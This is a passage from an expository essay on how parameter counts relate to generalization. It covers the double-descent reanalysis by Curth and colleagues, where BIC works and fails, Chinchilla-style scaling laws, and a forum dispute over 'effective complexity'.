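Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reply that the second descent comes from plotting the wrong quantity. They reran Belkin's experiments on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. In the tree experiment, the parameter count first grows by adding leaves to a single tree. Once that tree fits the training data perfectly it can't grow further, so the count then grows by averaging more trees. Either change alone gives a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, and the peak appears where the experimenter switches between them. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

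In linear regression with more features than training examples (d > n), finding the shortest coefficient vector that fits the data exactly is provably the same as computing n directions from the inputs alone, then fitting n coefficients to the labels by least squares. Extra features improve the directions, but the number of coefficients fitted to the labels stays at n.

To put everything on one axis, they write each prediction as a weighted sum of the training responses. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over whichever inputs one cares about. For least squares at the training inputs, it equals the generalized degrees of freedom. At new inputs it behaves differently. With n = 1,000 and independent standard normal inputs, its expected value has a simple formula:

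| Parameters d | Effective number at training inputs | Effective number at new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 111 |
| 500 | 500 | 1,002 |
| 900 | 900 | 9,091 |
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 10,101 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The last column rises until about d = n and then falls, so a model with 11,000 parameters can have nearly the same value as one with 100. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this number, the double descent curves from all three of Belkin's experiments became U-shaped.

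The middle column shows why a second descent never appeared in the classical literature. Classical studies usually measured error on new responses at the training inputs, where every interpolating model predicts exactly the training responses.

Part of the agreement at new inputs follows from arithmetic. If the weights do not depend on the responses, noise of variance σ² adds exactly σ²/n times the effective number to the average test error, so an error peak caused by noise must also appear as a peak in the effective number. However, the effective number does not determine the error by itself, because forests with more trees and regressions with more features predicted better at equal effective numbers. The plots therefore contain a family of U-shaped curves. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks, whose predictions are not weighted sums of this kind in any simple way.

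Test error is also a different quantity from the evidence, which BIC approximates. Chen, Wornell and Bu (2024), in *Gibbs-based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, estimated both for random-feature models as d and n grew together. Test error showed double descent but the evidence did not, and the size of the mismatch depended strongly on the prior. A penalty can therefore fail to track test error and still give an accurate estimate of the evidence, but BIC's estimate of the evidence is also far off in this regime.

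### Where BIC does work

In a 2024 paper in *Statistical Modelling*, Andrew McInerney and Kevin Burke used BIC to choose both the inputs and the hidden units of small feedforward networks. In their simulations, BIC recovered the true structure more often than selection by held-out performance. This is evidence against the claim that BIC is always useless for neural networks.

A made-up network of similar size shows why BIC can work. It has five inputs, three hidden units and one output, for a total of 22 weights. A fourth hidden unit would add seven weights, which BIC penalizes by 24 nats with 1,000 observations. If the unit is unnecessary, the improvement in fit stays bounded as n grows, as Rynkiewicz proved under suitable conditions, so BIC tends to leave it out. If the unit is real, BIC keeps it only if it explains variation worth at least about 5 percent of the noise variance. The penalty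 is still larger than the evidence justifies when the unit is redundant, but the excess is only some nats and mostly causes BIC to miss weak effects.

The same reasoning applies to other singular models. Drton and Plummer call the standard BIC a state-of-the-art method for many singular problems, such as choosing the number of components in a mixture, and note that it is consistent in many of them. In reduced-rank regression and factor analysis, the improvement from superfluous parameters is again bounded. In normal mixtures with unrestricted means, it can grow without limit, but only like log log n. At a million observations, log log n is 2.6, while log n is 13.8.

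Rahmouni cautions that the consistency of BIC depends on regularity, correct specification and the structure of the candidate set. The singular examples show that BIC can sometimes be consistent without regularity. Like the small networks, they have a short, fixed list of candidates, one of which contains the truth, and far more observations than parameters. BIC also requires the best fit for each candidate, which repeated optimization can find for a network with 22 weights. None of these conditions holds for a large image classifier or a language model.

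### Size as a resource

The parameter count determines a model's storage size exactly, for a given numerical precision, and its training compute approximately. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. Training a language model with d weights on n tokens takes about 6 × d × n arithmetic operations.

The parameter count d also limits the learning coefficient λ, which is at most d/2 under Watanabe's conditions and a smooth, positive prior. Those conditions include a bounded parameter space, which matters for the sine classifier because fitting arbitrary labels requires α to grow tenfold with each new point. Where the conditions hold, the leading penalty is at most (d/2) log n. If a model beats its rivals even with that maximum penalty, the evidence very probably favors it too when n is large. But a singular model can lose under BIC and still have the higher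 evidence, because its actual penalty may be smaller.

Scaling laws use the count in a third way. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a language model's loss from its size and its amount of training text. The form that DeepMind researchers used in 2022 is

loss ≈ c + a/d^r + b/n^s

where all the constants are positive. Here more parameters always lower the predicted loss. What stops developers from adding them is the budget, since doubling d at a fixed training cost halves n. The best-known example compares Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. Both took between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ operations, and Chinchilla was the better model.

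A statistical penalty would treat these models differently. For Gopher, (d/2) log n comes to 12.3 nats per training token, while guessing uniformly among its 32,000 possible tokens takes 10.4, so the penalty alone would make Gopher score worse than uniform guessing.

### When "effective complexity" explains nothing

People can keep defending a claim about parameter counts despite all this evidence by changing what the claim means, as an exchange on the online forum LessWrong shows. The post *Technical Predictions Related to AI Safety* states that the information in a training set must exceed the complexity of the model, as measured by its number of independent tunable parameters. A commenter objected that neural networks typically have more parameters than there are numbers in their training data, and avoid overfitting by methods such as dropout and early stopping. The commenter added that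 one could say these methods lower the "effective" complexity below the information in the data, but that the statement would then be close to a tautology. The post's author replied that this was indeed the claim.

The commenter added that a Bayesian can specify a model before knowing how much data there will be, which is also Neal's argument for very wide networks. The author agreed and treated Bayesian methods separately, so the dispute is about ordinary training.

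As first stated, the claim compares information with a number of parameters, so it needs a number of bits per parameter. BIC assigns 7.9 bits to each parameter at n = 60,000, which turns the claim into a rule that no digit classifier should have more than about 25,000 weights. That rule is substantive but false. No counterexample could refute the revised version if "effective complexity" means whatever is smaller than the data's information in networks that generalize.

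To escape the tautology, the measurement must be defined without reference to how well the network generalizes, and its scale must be fixed before anyone looks at the results. It must also be able to exceed the information in the data. Nakkiran's effective model complexity meets most of these requirements, apart from its somewhat arbitrary error threshold. It needs only training error, and it exceeds n in the second descent, where the networks are often the best ones. Early stopping lowers it, as the author's reply would suggest, but many networks generalize well without early stopping. Zhang's Inception network reached 86 percent test accuracy with no dropout, weight decay or data augmentation, after fitting every training label.

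A prequential code also qualifies, because it can be longer than the code for guessing, as it typically is for random labels. But it supports a different claim from the one in the post, because it limits the length of the whole message, not the number of weights.

The counts based on curvature or on sampling nearby weights require no test data, but they are less reliable because they depend strongly on a scale that the user chooses, as the Pythia measurements showed. Anyone who picks the scale after seeing which networks generalize can make the count larger or smaller than the information in the data.
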